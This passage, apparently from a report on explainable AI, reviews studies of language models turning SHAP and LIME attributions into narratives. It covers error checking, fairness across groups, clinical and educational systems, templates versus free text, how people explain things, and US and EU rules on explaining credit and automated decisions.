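*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) used the list of mismatches to make the language model correct its own text. The study tested this on 100 narratives about students, borrowers, football teams and patients, the worst of four batches, chosen so that there would be plenty to correct. The check found at least one error in 30 of them. In the best setup, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told which features had a wrong rank, sign or value, and rewrote the text. Six faulty narratives remained after the first revision and three after the second.

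The same notes worked less well for other models. After two revisions, Mistral Medium 3.1 still had 21 faulty narratives and Llama 3.3 70B had 23. The notes named the error, but the model had to find the right answer in its long prompt. When the system also gave the correction, the numbers fell to 8 and 13 if a language model wrote the instructions, and to 5 and 12 if fixed rules produced them.

He and Martens also tried adding a language model solely to make the text flow better. This undid most of the gains, leaving 28 faulty narratives with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 47 with Mistral Medium 3.1. The added model suggested grouping related features, which broke the order of importance. It could also suggest reversing a feature's effect to fit common sense. A developer who polishes a narrative after checking it should therefore check it again.

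Some of the remaining "errors" were mistakes by the checker. If a narrative describes one feature's effect as "slight" and another's as "minor", it is hard for anyone to tell which ranks higher. When He and Martens checked each narrative by majority vote among five different models, the best setup had only one faulty narrative left. More rounds of revision helped less, and in a run of ten, most of the improvement came in the first two.

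These error rates cover only the errors that the check can detect. If the narrative leaves out a feature value, He and Martens count that value as correct, so vague text can get a perfect score for values. Both teams also assume that the SHAP table is right. The misleading sentence about library visits would pass the check.

### Six kinds of distortion

A narrative can differ from its table in at least six ways. The examples below all concern the invented student, and the last column shows whether checking rank, sign and value would catch the problem.

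| Distortion | Example | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign | "Her frequent logins raised the estimate." | Yes |
| Wrong order | "Her commute mattered more than her quiz results." | Yes |
| Omission | "The estimate reflects her missed submissions." | Not reliably |
| Invented cause | "She has lost motivation since the autumn." | No |
| Added background knowledge | "Long commutes leave students less time to study." | No |
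| Wrong unit | "Missed submissions raised her risk by 25%." | No |

Models are most likely to write the wrong sign when the table is surprising. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the order and every sign in their tables, then asked four models to write narratives from them. The models should have reproduced the false signs, but they wrote the original sign for 15% to 31% of the features, compared with about 4% expected from their normal error rate. In the student data, they did this most often for past course failures, perhaps because it is hard to explain why failing more courses would help a student pass.

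The narrative is supposed to describe the predictive model, including any absurd patterns it has learned, so a language model shouldn't correct a table that looks absurd. He and Martens found a case of this with an unaltered table. A lack of family support had pushed one student's prediction towards passing, but the narrative presented it as a drawback. A teacher reading a faithful version might have noticed that something was wrong with the model, which the corrected version hides.

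Information is often left out before the language model writes anything. If the program keeps only the top three rows, it drops the invented student's logins, the only feature in her favour. The narrative can then include every row the model was given and still make her case look more one-sided than it was.

An invented cause is a claim about this student that nothing in the data supports, whereas background knowledge is a claim about the world in general and may well be true. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues deliberately told the language models to suggest why each feature might matter, because such remarks help turn a list into a story. But a reader may then think the predictive model has learned that commuting cuts into study time, when it has only learned a pattern linking commutes with failing.

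They also tried to catch unreasonable background claims automatically by measuring perplexity, which is higher when a language model finds text less probable. This worked on isolated sentences, where perplexity rose for 42 of the 47 claims they edited by hand to make less reasonable. But in the narratives from the reversed tables, the claims often had lower perplexity than the originals. The models had apparently generated plausible-sounding reasons for implausible facts, so a person who knows the subject still has to judge these sentences.

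### Why +0.5 has no fixed meaning in points

The invented student's SHAP values are in units of probability, so +0.25 means an increase of 25 percentage points. A reader could misread "raised her risk by 25%" as a quarter more than the 20% baseline, or as a total risk of 25%.

The problem is worse with models such as logistic regression and many boosted decision trees, which add up evidence in log-odds. SHAP tools often report the contributions for these models in the same units. For a probability *p*,

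$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 20% means odds of 0.20 to 0.80, or 0.25. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by *e*^0.5, about 1.65, wherever the prediction starts. The effect on the probability depends on the starting point:

| Starting probability | Odds before | Odds after | New probability | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.41 | 29% | +9 points |
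| 50% | 1.00 | 1.65 | 62% | +12 points |
| 90% | 9.00 | 14.84 | 94% | +4 points |

A program that always translates +0.5 as "adds 12 points" is right only for a prediction that starts at 50%. A language model given the number without its unit could make a larger error and write "adds 50 points".

With several features, the number of percentage points each one adds depends on the order in which you count them, because each starts from the estimate the previous ones produced. Suppose the baseline is 20%, and missed submissions and quiz results each contribute +0.5. Whichever you count first adds 9 points, raising the estimate from 20% to 29%, and the other adds 11, raising it to about 40%.

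A developer can avoid this by computing the SHAP values in probability units, as Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues did. Otherwise the text can give the final probability and describe each feature only by its direction and rank. Explingo's prompt states the units of the contributions, which should help, but someone still has to supply the right units. The check of rank, sign and value doesn't catch a mistake in the units, because it compares the features' own values, such as six submissions or nine logins, and not the sizes of their contributions.

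### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

An average error rate can also hide which readers get the errors. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, studied 400 people with unfavourable predictions in data on credit, employment, school and law-school admission. They trained the predictive models without protected attributes such as sex, race, age or health. Five language models then explained each prediction under three conditions: with the person's protected attributes in the prompt, with them removed, and with one of them changed.

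The share of features with the right sign ranged from 71% for GPT-4o mini to 99% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most wrong signs came from presenting a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the decision against them. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. The two smallest models described more than half of all favourable features this way, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

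Certain facts triggered these mistakes regardless of who the person was, so groups in which those facts were more common were hurt more. In the employment data, one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as counting against them in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so the narratives gave the most important feature the right sign for 70% of men but only 37% of women. Changing young employees' age label to an older band barely changed the narratives' accuracy, which confirms that the label was not the trigger.

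The language models invented causes when the table contained no reason for the bad news. In a third of the student cases, the three main features all pointed towards passing, but the predictive model still put the student above the low threshold for remedial classes. Two Mistral models then described strengths as risks. In one narrative, students who had never failed a class were told that they had "faced challenges in the past".

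The protected attributes affected what the narratives included. The predictive model for students did not use their health as an input, and the prompt included this fact. Even so, GPT-4o mini's narratives mentioned health for 28% of students in poorer health and 2% of the others, and nearly half of these mentions were claims that health affected the outcome. Changing only the health label to "bad" raised the share of narratives that mentioned health from 2% to 44%. A student who read that her health had affected the outcome could reasonably conclude that the school had marked her down for being ill.

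Even a true statement can make an explanation less complete. In 38% of narratives for non-white law-school applicants and 12% of those for white applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a note that race and gender had played no part in the decision. The narratives had a 250-word limit, so these notes left less room for the explanation. Non-white applicants' narratives covered about 15% of the features outside the top three when the prompt included race, compared with 28% when it didn't.

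Removing protected attributes from the prompt got rid of almost all the health remarks and disclaimers. It did not fix the wrong signs, which came from other facts, and with GPT-4o mini it led to more invented values for women and young employees. Only the two most expensive models, with the attributes removed, showed no significant differences between groups. The study used one prompt and 100 people per dataset, so smaller differences may have gone unnoticed. Some differences may also be fair. In the law-school data, more women than men had above-average grades, and the narratives were more likely to mention grades when they were above average.

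### NEURON's account of heart-failure risk

Clinical narratives are harder to compare with any one table because they combine more kinds of evidence. *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts whether intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. A language model then writes an explanation from the SHAP values, the patient's notes, a medical vocabulary and a set of clinical thresholds.

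Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared 30 narratives generated from the same patient data with SHAP values written out as plain text. Another language model scored both from 0 to 1. On sense-making, roughly how well an explanation picks out and organises what matters to a clinician, the narratives scored 0.793 and the SHAP text 0.270. On faithfulness, they scored almost the same, 0.761 and 0.753. The narratives were apparently much easier to follow, but not noticeably more faithful to the model.

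They also left things out. On average, the features they mentioned accounted for 94% of the attribution, counting only named features with a contribution of at least 0.01. But only 72% of the items they should have reported had the correct name, value and direction. The 94% also excludes 32 inputs that encode the patient's medical codes as abstract numbers. These inputs improved the predictions, but a clinician can't interpret any of them individually, so the system merged them into one unnamed factor, which doesn't give readers a usable explanation of that part of the model's reasoning.

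No clinicians took part in the scoring, though Chandrasekaran and colleagues plan to involve them next. A language-model judge may give higher scores to prose that resembles its own. When the system used a small model, some narratives said that a patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two heart drugs, when the data showed otherwise. A clinician would take that kind of error seriously. The larger model was more reliable but still sometimes added information from outside its sources.

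NEURON's final paragraph combines all the evidence, and the prompt forbids any mention of SHAP or attribution. One sample describes a patient's low oxygen as "likely due to pulmonary edema" (fluid in the lungs). That explanation may be sound, but a clinician who saw only the paragraph could not tell whether it came from the notes, the predictive model or the language model's general knowledge.

### Templates or free text

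A simpler way to keep a narrative faithful is to have ordinary code fill in a template, which is a fixed sentence with gaps, such as "Compared with the average student, [feature] ([value]) [raised/lowered] the estimate." The code takes the verb from the sign of the effect and the order of the sentences from the table, so it cannot reverse an effect to fit common sense, add a remark about a student's health or invent a drug. A developer can test every sentence before anyone reads it, and two students with the same table get the same text.

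The case for templates remains strong even as language models improve. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 98.6% of signs right in the fairness study, where each narrative covered three features. At that rate, 1,000 narratives would contain about 42 wrong signs, each in a fluent paragraph with nothing to alert the reader to the error. Revision would remove many of them, but a template would not have produced them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for part of their system, NEURON. To reduce invented content, they use ordinary code to write the sections on SHAP values and patient measurements, then give those sections to the language model ready-made.

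Text can be correct and still not help its reader. The SHAP text that scored 0.270 for sense-making in the NEURON comparison is close to what a template would produce, and lay readers tend to find narratives more convincing than raw attributions. Four template sentences about the invented student would list four facts without showing that the missed work and the falling quiz results might be related. Template writers also have to foresee every combination of features, and a mistake in a template affects every reader. A fixed sentence that translates every +0.5 in log-odds as "adds 12 points" will be wrong for nearly every student.

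For most schools, it is safer to have code write the sentences that contain names, values and directions, and to use a language model only for a separate, clearly labelled passage. The invented student's teacher would first read that missed submissions raised the estimate most and that frequent logins lowered it slightly. Below that, the teacher could read a suggestion, marked as not coming from the model, to ask the student whether something has made it hard to hand in work. The developer would still have to check that passage for invented causes and find evidence that the SHAP table describes the model.

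## Choosing what to tell a particular reader

A message can accurately report a SHAP table that accurately reflects the model and still be wrong for its reader. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the philosopher Hanson on a fatal carriage accident. The physician attributes the death to haemorrhage, the barrister to the driver's negligence, the carriage-builder to a faulty brake and the town planner to tall shrubs at the turning. None of these explanations is truer than the others. A developer who turns a table of attributions into three sentences also chooses among true explanations, often without noticing.

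### How people explain things to each other

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy and psychology, on how people give and judge everyday explanations. He found that these explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

Someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of some other event, which Miller calls the foil. *Explainable AI* (2017) adds that such a question is often easier to answer than a request for every cause, because the explainer only has to know how the two cases differ.

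The invented student's SHAP values explain why her estimate differs from the average prediction, 0.20. Her teacher may want a different comparison. Suppose the model put her risk at 0.37 in October, and only her missed submissions have changed since. If the teacher asks why the estimate has gone up, the answer is the missed submissions alone, because her commute was just as long in October. If the teacher instead asks why the system flagged her but not a classmate who has also missed six submissions, the answer must be some other difference between the two students.

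A translation should therefore state its foil. When the reader hasn't supplied one, Miller suggests comparing the case with a normal case. If a system diagnoses a patient with glaucoma, the explanation could show her how she differs from typical patients without it.

People also rarely expect to hear every cause. They pick one or two, and they favour causes that are unusual, recent or under someone's control. In one experiment that Miller describes, participants read about a man who came home late and found his wife unconscious. Four events had delayed him, and only one, a stop at a bar, was under his control. When asked which event they would undo, participants overwhelmingly chose the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence.

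Adding weak reasons to strong ones can make readers give the strong ones less weight. Tetlock and Boettger, whose work Miller also reviews, asked people to predict the grades of a student called David, who studied either three or 31 hours a week. When the description also included irrelevant facts, people predicted higher grades for the David who studied three hours and lower grades for the one who studied 31. The effect disappeared in a later study where participants were told the facts had been picked at random. Readers apparently assume that whatever they are told must matter. A teacher who sees the invented student's commute in a message may give it more weight than its +0.05 justifies, and give the student's missed work too little.

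A reader may need to be told more than one cause. Miller cites a study of song recommendations in which people liked correct but incomplete explanations least and asked for clarification more often when given them.

Finally, people fit an explanation to what they think the listener knows. In another experiment, participants explained why a boy named George had assaulted someone at school. They talked about the circumstances of the fight if they believed the listener already knew about George's character, and about his character if they believed the listener already knew the circumstances. The teacher who collects the invented student's homework knows about the missing work, so the fall in the student's quiz average may be the only new information in the message. The student's personal tutor may know neither fact. A program can allow for this only if it has some record of what each reader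 has seen.

Small changes in wording also show what the speaker believes. "She went back because the key is in the house" suggests that the speaker agrees the key is there, while "because she thinks the key is in the house" doesn't indicate whether the speaker agrees. "Her commute puts her at risk" and "The model counts her commute as a risk" differ in the same way, and only the second accurately describes a SHAP value.

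Miller's survey reports that people find statistical relationships unsatisfying as explanations unless a cause comes with them. SHAP values usually describe associations, so a program that gave readers the kind of explanation they like best would have to make up the causes. Developers can use Miller's account to choose which facts in the signal to include, but not to fill in missing facts.

### When the strongest reason cannot be changed

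Suppose a second student has an estimated risk of 0.58. The model starts from a baseline of 0.20 and adds 0.30 because he failed a course last year and 0.08 because he has missed some submissions. He can't change last year's result, and he may not want to be reminded of it.

A program that shows a student only the factors he can control would list his missing submissions. The explanation would be true, but he would reasonably conclude that they were the main reason for his high estimate. If he then handed in all the work and the estimate fell only to 0.51, he might decide that the system was broken or that effort was pointless.

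A message that mentions only last year's failure is no better, since it gives him nothing to do. The message can include both the main reason for the estimate and what he can change: "Most of this estimate comes from last year's result, which you cannot change. If you handed in the missing work, the estimate would fall from 58% to 51%." The 51% has to come from running the model again with the work marked as handed in, and his real chances might improve by more or less than the difference between the two estimates.

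A tutor might prefer to tell the student this in person and begin with the missing work. The order and tone can vary with the reader, but every version should identify the same main factor. Mr Bianchi's case shows that people look for causes they can control, but not that they are better off hearing only about those. The student's teacher may need to know about the failed course because the student never learned the material that this year's course builds on. If the record is wrong, the student needs to know that the model used it before he can ask the school to correct it.

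Some factors, such as a parent's unemployment or a student's poor health, are hurtful however carefully they are worded. If a school would be unwilling to tell a student that such a fact raised his estimate, it should ask whether the model ought to use the fact at all. Leaving the fact out of the message avoids embarrassment, but it also keeps anyone from objecting to its use.

### Starting from the reader's questions

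One way to choose the content is to find out what readers want to know before building anything. Liao and colleagues interviewed designers of AI products and compiled a bank of 31 typical questions. The questions cover the data, the output, the model's accuracy, its overall logic, the reasons for one prediction and what would happen if an input changed. Slack, Krishna and colleagues later used them to check the system they describe in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (2022).

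Many of these need a different signal, so a better paragraph about the SHAP values would not answer them. For the invented student's teacher, the match might look like this:

| Question | What answers it |
|---|---|
| "How often do students like her fail?" | Past results for similar scores |
| "Why is her estimate above average?" | SHAP values, with the baseline stated |
| "Why has it gone up since October?" | The inputs that changed |
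| "What if she hands in the missing work?" | A second run of the model |
| "Would tutoring help her?" | Evidence from students who had tutoring |

The last row matters most to many teachers, and the predictive model has nothing to offer on it.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from questions in this way in *Beyond Scores*. They asked seven schoolteachers in China, with three to 32 years' experience, how they would judge a student they didn't know from a test paper. All seven looked at whether the answers were right and how hard the questions were. Six also checked whether questions went beyond what the class had studied, and six looked for typical mistakes. Most of this requires information about the test, which a list of facts about the student would leave out. All seven also wanted to know how an AI system had reached its assessment, and six said they would challenge an assessment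 that conflicted with their own.

Wei and colleagues then built a tool that shows the chain of evidence from a student's answers to the diagnosis and addresses why the model reached that diagnosis rather than another. In a single session with 21 trainee teachers, those who used it made smaller errors in assessing students, which the researchers rightly call preliminary evidence. Interviews are also limited because people ask about what they already know to look for. How the system treats a group of students was not among the seven teachers' main concerns, but somebody should still check it.

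### A short version with a longer one beneath it

Readers with different needs can also share one explanation if it comes in layers. In the invented student example, the teacher might first see "The model estimates a 62% chance that she will fail, mainly because of missed submissions." A click would show the other three factors and whether each raises or lowers the estimate. A second click would show the SHAP values, the baseline, the method and the model's record of errors.

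Bello and colleagues propose a related scheme with three levels. The first concerns how faithfully an explanation reflects the model, the second brings in the knowledge of the people who use it, and the third puts the result into language for the public. Their case studies show how the levels fit together but not whether readers benefit.

Many people read only the first layer of a layered explanation, as Wintle and colleagues found when they put definitions behind a link. Anything that could change the reader's decision therefore belongs at the top, including a warning that the model has little data on students like this one. The lower layers should add detail to the first sentence without contradicting it.

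In *Mind the XAI Gap*, Paraschou, Arapakis and colleagues (2025) had a language model write expert and lay explanations together. They used fitness-tracker and questionnaire data from 71 people. An algorithm sorted the records into two clusters, which the researchers labelled positive and negative well-being. For each record, the language model then had to give experts a list of features with importance values, and give everyone else a paragraph explaining the most influential features.

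Most of the systems described so far start from a finished attribution. This one instead gives the language model a few worked examples of LIME explanations and asks it to estimate the importance values for a new record. Given several examples, Llama 3 8B ranked the features much as LIME did, with an average correlation of 0.92 over 20 records, compared with 0.01 when it was given none. The model never had access to the classifier that LIME was explaining, so it had evidently learned to imitate LIME's output. This imitation may fail on unusual records, where an explanation matters most.

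The sample lay paragraph that Paraschou and colleagues print has its own problems. It reports a step count of 502.444 for one hour on a Thursday, then 287 minutes of light exertion without giving the period. It also says that low activity "may be contributing to" negative well-being, which presents a reason for the classification as a possible cause of the person's state.

In their user study, 56 participants rated explanations on a scale from −3 to 3. At first, 25 of them saw only a LIME chart and 31 saw only a paragraph. For practical quality, which covers ease, clarity, efficiency and support, the chart averaged 0.17 and the paragraph 0.46, a difference that was not statistically significant. After everyone had seen both, the chart's score dropped to −0.16 and the paragraph's rose to 1.00, and the difference was significant.

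The side-by-side result is more striking, but the first comparison is closer to real use, where a reader sees only one explanation. Neither part tested whether participants understood the prediction. Also, 39 of the 56 participants came from science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so the study doesn't show how well the paragraphs would serve readers who struggle with numbers.

### Letting the reader ask

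A dialogue system can let readers choose what they are told. Slack and colleagues built TalkToModel, which answers typed questions about a predictive model.

1. A language model translates the question into a short command in a small programming language. "What if we increased BMI by 10 for patients over 30?" becomes an instruction to select those patients, change one value and predict again.
2. Ordinary code runs the command on the predictive model and the data.
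3. A template turns the result into a sentence.

In one diabetes example, the share of patients over 30 whom the model predicts to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9% when BMI goes up by 10. The language model only translates the user's question into a command, so it can't add an invented number or cause to the answer. It can still misread the question, and the user then gets a correct answer to a different question. The best version got between 64% and 77% of test translations exactly right, depending on the dataset, and did much worse on combinations of commands it had not seen in training. Language models have improved a great deal since 2022, so a system built now should misread fewer questions. The answer templates also repeat the group ("On data with age greater than 30") and the change, so an attentive user can notice a mismatch.

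TalkToModel also chooses the attribution method. It runs several methods, slightly alters the features each one ranks highest, and keeps the method for which these alterations change the prediction most. This spares the user a technical decision but hides any disagreement between the methods.

Slack and colleagues tested TalkToModel with 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no machine-learning experience, and 13 machine-learning professionals. Each person answered five questions about a diabetes model using TalkToModel and five using a point-and-click dashboard.

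| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Professionals: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Professionals: correct, of those answered | 62.5% | 100% |

The healthcare workers got about 79% of the questions right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard, counting unanswered questions as failures. They and the professionals were also faster with TalkToModel, with a median of 76 seconds per question instead of 159. But only about half of the professionals said they would rather use it in future, and one wrote that they would almost always prefer to look at the data directly.

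However, the researchers supplied the questions, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient, and each had a definite answer. The study shows that dialogue helps people look things up in a model. A nurse on a ward would also have to think of the right question, and might never ask how often the model is wrong. A dialogue system therefore still needs a good opening message that states the model's main limits.

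### iLLuMinaTE's explanations for students

Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024), in *iLLuMinaTE*, turned Miller's account into a working system for online courses. It starts by predicting whether a student will pass, based on their first five weeks of activity. The model's 45 features include how regularly the student studies and how often they pause videos. Three stages follow, named after steps in human explanation.

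In the first stage, "causal connection", LIME or one of two other methods finds the features behind a prediction. Despite the stage's name, these are not the causes of a student's failure. In the second, "explanation selection", a language model picks out what matters, following one of eight sets of instructions, most of them based on a theory of explanation. Under one set, the language model looks for causes that are unusual, recent and within the student's control. Under another, it looks for causes the student doesn't already know, but it has to guess what the student knows because the prompt describes only the course, the model and the student's activity. In the third stage, "explanation presentation", the language model shortens the result into feedback about the student's goal, current progress and next step.

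For the preference study, researchers recruited 114 university students online and told them that the explanations were about their own performance in three courses. Each time, students chose among four explanations, three from iLLuMinaTE and one that showed a standard method's output with a brief text and a chart. They preferred an iLLuMinaTE explanation 89.52% of the time, clearly more than the 75% expected if they had picked at random. They also rated iLLuMinaTE's explanations more useful, giving a contrastive version 4.18 out of 5 and the standard explanations 3.59.

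The study is less useful for choosing a theory, because the ratings did not differ significantly between theories. Students may just have liked clearer writing and better charts. Still, the result suggests that a developer need not spend long choosing between, say, a contrastive prompt and one about unusual conditions.

Swamy and colleagues also report that the explanations could improve performance by 13.5% to 20.7% on average, depending on the first-stage method. They simulated these gains, without anyone studying differently or taking an exam. Each participant chose an action, such as studying more regularly, and the researchers raised the matching features in student data and reran a predictive model. The gains are therefore evidence that participants chose actions that raise the model's predictions.

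The instruction to focus on what students can control would hide the failed course from the second invented student. He might well have preferred an explanation that left it out, and his preference would have counted as a success in a preference study.

### Reasons for refusing credit

For decades, lenders in the United States have had to choose which reasons to give applicants they reject. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying only that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

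The commentary accepts several ways of deriving the reasons from a score. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Another uses the average among all applicants. Take an invented lender with a pass mark of 170:

| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 70 | 95 |
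| Card balances | 45 | 72 | 65 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 135 | 172 | 200 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant falls furthest behind on card balances, by 27 points. Compared with everyone, the largest gap is 35 points, for payment history. The lender may lawfully list either first. The choice of comparison group determines the main reason, as it does for the invented student, and the refused applicant usually won't know which group the lender used. The comparison with people who just passed is probably more helpful to someone who plans to apply again, but matching that group on card balances would still leave this applicant eight points short.

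A complex model has no table of points, so a lender might use SHAP values with one of these groups as the baseline. The commentary allows other methods if they produce substantially similar results.

Regulation B requires a lender to give every principal reason for its decision, even an uncomfortable or puzzling one. If the age of a car was a principal reason, the lender must name it even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted, so the notice can say "length of residence" without saying that it was too short, and the applicant may not learn what to change. The lender also doesn't have to reveal its formula, so trade secrets seldom prevent a lawful notice.

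The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, took the position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a lender could not use an algorithm so complex that the lender was unable to give specific reasons. It withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), but lenders must still give specific reasons because the withdrawal did not repeal ECOA or Regulation B. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires notices from anyone who takes adverse action based on a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers (Federal Register, 2024).

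### What European law requires

EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check.

The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this, because an ordinary person could not use either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. A list of SHAP values does not provide this kind of what-if explanation.

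The credit company had claimed trade secrecy. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests in the particular case and decides how much the customer may see. National law may not replace this decision with a general ban on access.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in education, employment and credit. Article 14 requires that the design of such a system enable the people who oversee it to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, guard against relying on it too much, and override it. Trade secrets are less of an obstacle here, because the information goes to the system's operators and not to the public.

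Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision can ask for an explanation if an organisation based the decision on one of the listed high-risk systems, and if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A school could not meet this requirement with SHAP values alone, because they leave out what the staff did with the score. The article has no exception for trade secrets, but restrictions in other EU or national law take precedence over it.

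According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the start of the high-risk duties has moved to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as education and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 14 follows this timetable. Article 86 lies outside the Act's chapter on high-risk requirements, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. But the right it grants applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect until the rules that define those systems apply.

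### Does tailoring become telling people what they accept?

A writer who tailors an explanation to its reader may end up writing whatever the reader will believe. Miller writes that if the goal is trust, a simpler explanation that people understand and accept may work better than one that is more likely to be true. The studies of iLLuMinaTE and of the paired expert and lay versions both measured what people liked. A developer who kept adjusting prompts to raise such ratings could end up with explanations that contain no false sentences but never mention a failed course, an unflattering comparison or a weakness in the model.

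But selection is unavoidable. A teacher who gets all 40 features of a model will read a few and ignore the rest, and David's example suggests that the extra facts would blur her judgement. Whether an omission is justified depends on the reason for it. Leaving out the commute helps answer the teacher's question about what had changed since October, while leaving out the failed course because students dislike hearing about it only helps the ratings.

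A developer can check for the second kind by comparing the messages for the second invented student and his teacher. The messages should differ in how much detail they give but name the same main factor and give the same estimate. Both readers should be able to reach the full table. The developer should also measure something besides preference, such as whether readers can correctly name the main reason afterwards.

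This reply is strongest when the writer and the reader want the same thing, as a school and its students mostly do. A lender may prefer the explanation least likely to lead to an appeal, and it decides which question the notice answers. That is a good reason for the law to require lenders to give their actual principal reasons, even unwelcome ones, and for someone else to judge whether a lender's claims of secrecy are justified.

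## Feedback for teachers and students from learning data

A learning analytics dashboard shows many translated numbers on one screen. Some are activity counts, such as logins or finished exercises, and some are predictions, such as the invented student's 62% chance of failing. Others are skill estimates, which a model calculates from a student's answers to indicate how well she has mastered a topic.

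A skill estimate can differ a good deal from the test mark it resembles. Wei and colleagues built XIA, their tool for trainee teachers, on a neural network that accounts for how hard each question is and how well it separates strong students from weak ones. In one example, a student gets the first of three questions right and the other two wrong, and the model estimates her mastery at 40%. If she had got only the second question right, the estimate would have been 34%, because the first question carries more weight. One trainee wondered why a student who had answered everything correctly still had a mastery of 70%, which as a test mark would mean that three answers in ten were wrong.

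People can understand a number and still not know what to do next. A result of 40% for fractions doesn't show whether the teacher should teach the topic again, set more exercises or check that the questions were fair. Wei and colleagues observe that many diagnostic tools stop at the result and present it in technical terms that teachers don't use in class. According to *When learning analytics dashboard is explainable*, students may also find the data unclear or irrelevant, or distrust it because they can't see where it came from. Demszky, Hicke and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning*, cite a systematic review of dashboards for students that found little effect on achievement and gains only in participation.

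### Adding explanations to the numbers

One remedy is to put written explanations beside the charts. Deriyeva and Paassen asked 12 people with university teaching experience to rate three versions of a dashboard, in random order, for two simulated students. One version had no explanations. The other two had explanations and recommendations, written by human teachers in one and by a language model, Qwen 32B, in the other. The table shows how much higher the educators rated one version than another, in Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation). By convention, a *d* of 0.8 or more is large.

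| Comparison | Skill explanations | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers' text over no text | 0.82 | 2.40 |
| Model's text over no text | 2.20 | 3.65 |
| Model's text over teachers' text | 1.34 | 0.95 |

The bare dashboard contained no recommendations, so its poor rating for them means little. The comparison between the model's explanations and the teachers' is more interesting, but Deriyeva and Paassen say the model's were longer and more detailed, and the teachers' had flaws. Steyvers and colleagues found that people trust longer explanations of quiz answers more, even when the extra text doesn't help them judge the answers. The educators were also guessing what would help students, and no student used the dashboard. The study gives developers a reason to try model-written explanations, but not to expect that students will learn more from them.

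*When learning analytics dashboard is explainable* did measure learning, with 39 university students who were not native speakers of English. Each student wrote an abstract for a research paper on music education with help from the language model DeepSeek-R1, which also scored their progress for a dashboard. Seventeen students, chosen at random, saw only charts. The other 22 could also click on a score to read the model's reasoning and suggestions, and ask follow-up questions.

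The abstracts were about equally good. They averaged 15.73 points out of 21 with explanations and 14.94 without, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.52). But on a ten-question test about how to write abstracts, the students who had explanations averaged 90% and the others 82% (*p* = 0.026). The two results may differ because a student with a language model can produce a decent abstract without understanding much about how to write one.

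The groups' test scores differ by less than one question, and the study reports no pretest, so one group may have known more from the start. The students with explanations also got suggestions and a tutor-like chat, so they may have learned from this extra teaching rather than from finding out why the dashboard gave them a particular score.

Wei and colleagues tried to separate these effects with three groups of seven trainee teachers. One group had no tool, one saw statistics such as question difficulty and class averages, and one saw the statistics with explanations of the model's diagnosis. All the trainees estimated students' mastery of several topics before and after learning about the tool. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error fell by 0.063 in the group with explanations, by 0.033 in the group with only statistics and by 0.013 in the group with no tool. Only the improvement in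 the group with explanations was statistically significant, and it was not significantly larger than the change in the group with no tool (*p* = 0.46). With seven people per group, a difference between groups would have had to be very large to be significant.

The word "error" is also a problem because nobody can observe mastery directly. Wei and colleagues instead compared the trainees' estimates with those of the same type of model that XIA uses, fitted to about 25 answers per student on each topic. The model's estimates rose and fell with the students' actual success rates, but some of the improvement may be trainees coming to agree with the model. One feature explicitly encouraged this. If a trainee thought a student's mastery was 34% and the model estimated 52%, XIA would show the answers it would expect at 34%, perhaps all three wrong. One trainee said this made her question her own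 evaluation. That is useful when the model's estimate is right, but harmful if it leads a teacher to doubt a correct judgment.

The trainees' attitudes to assessment changed more clearly. In questionnaires, both groups that used a tool reported more reflection and better self-regulation, and adding explanations did not significantly increase either. Only the group that received explanations became more aware of what assessment is for, gaining 0.68 points on a seven-point scale.

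### Turning classroom talk into messages

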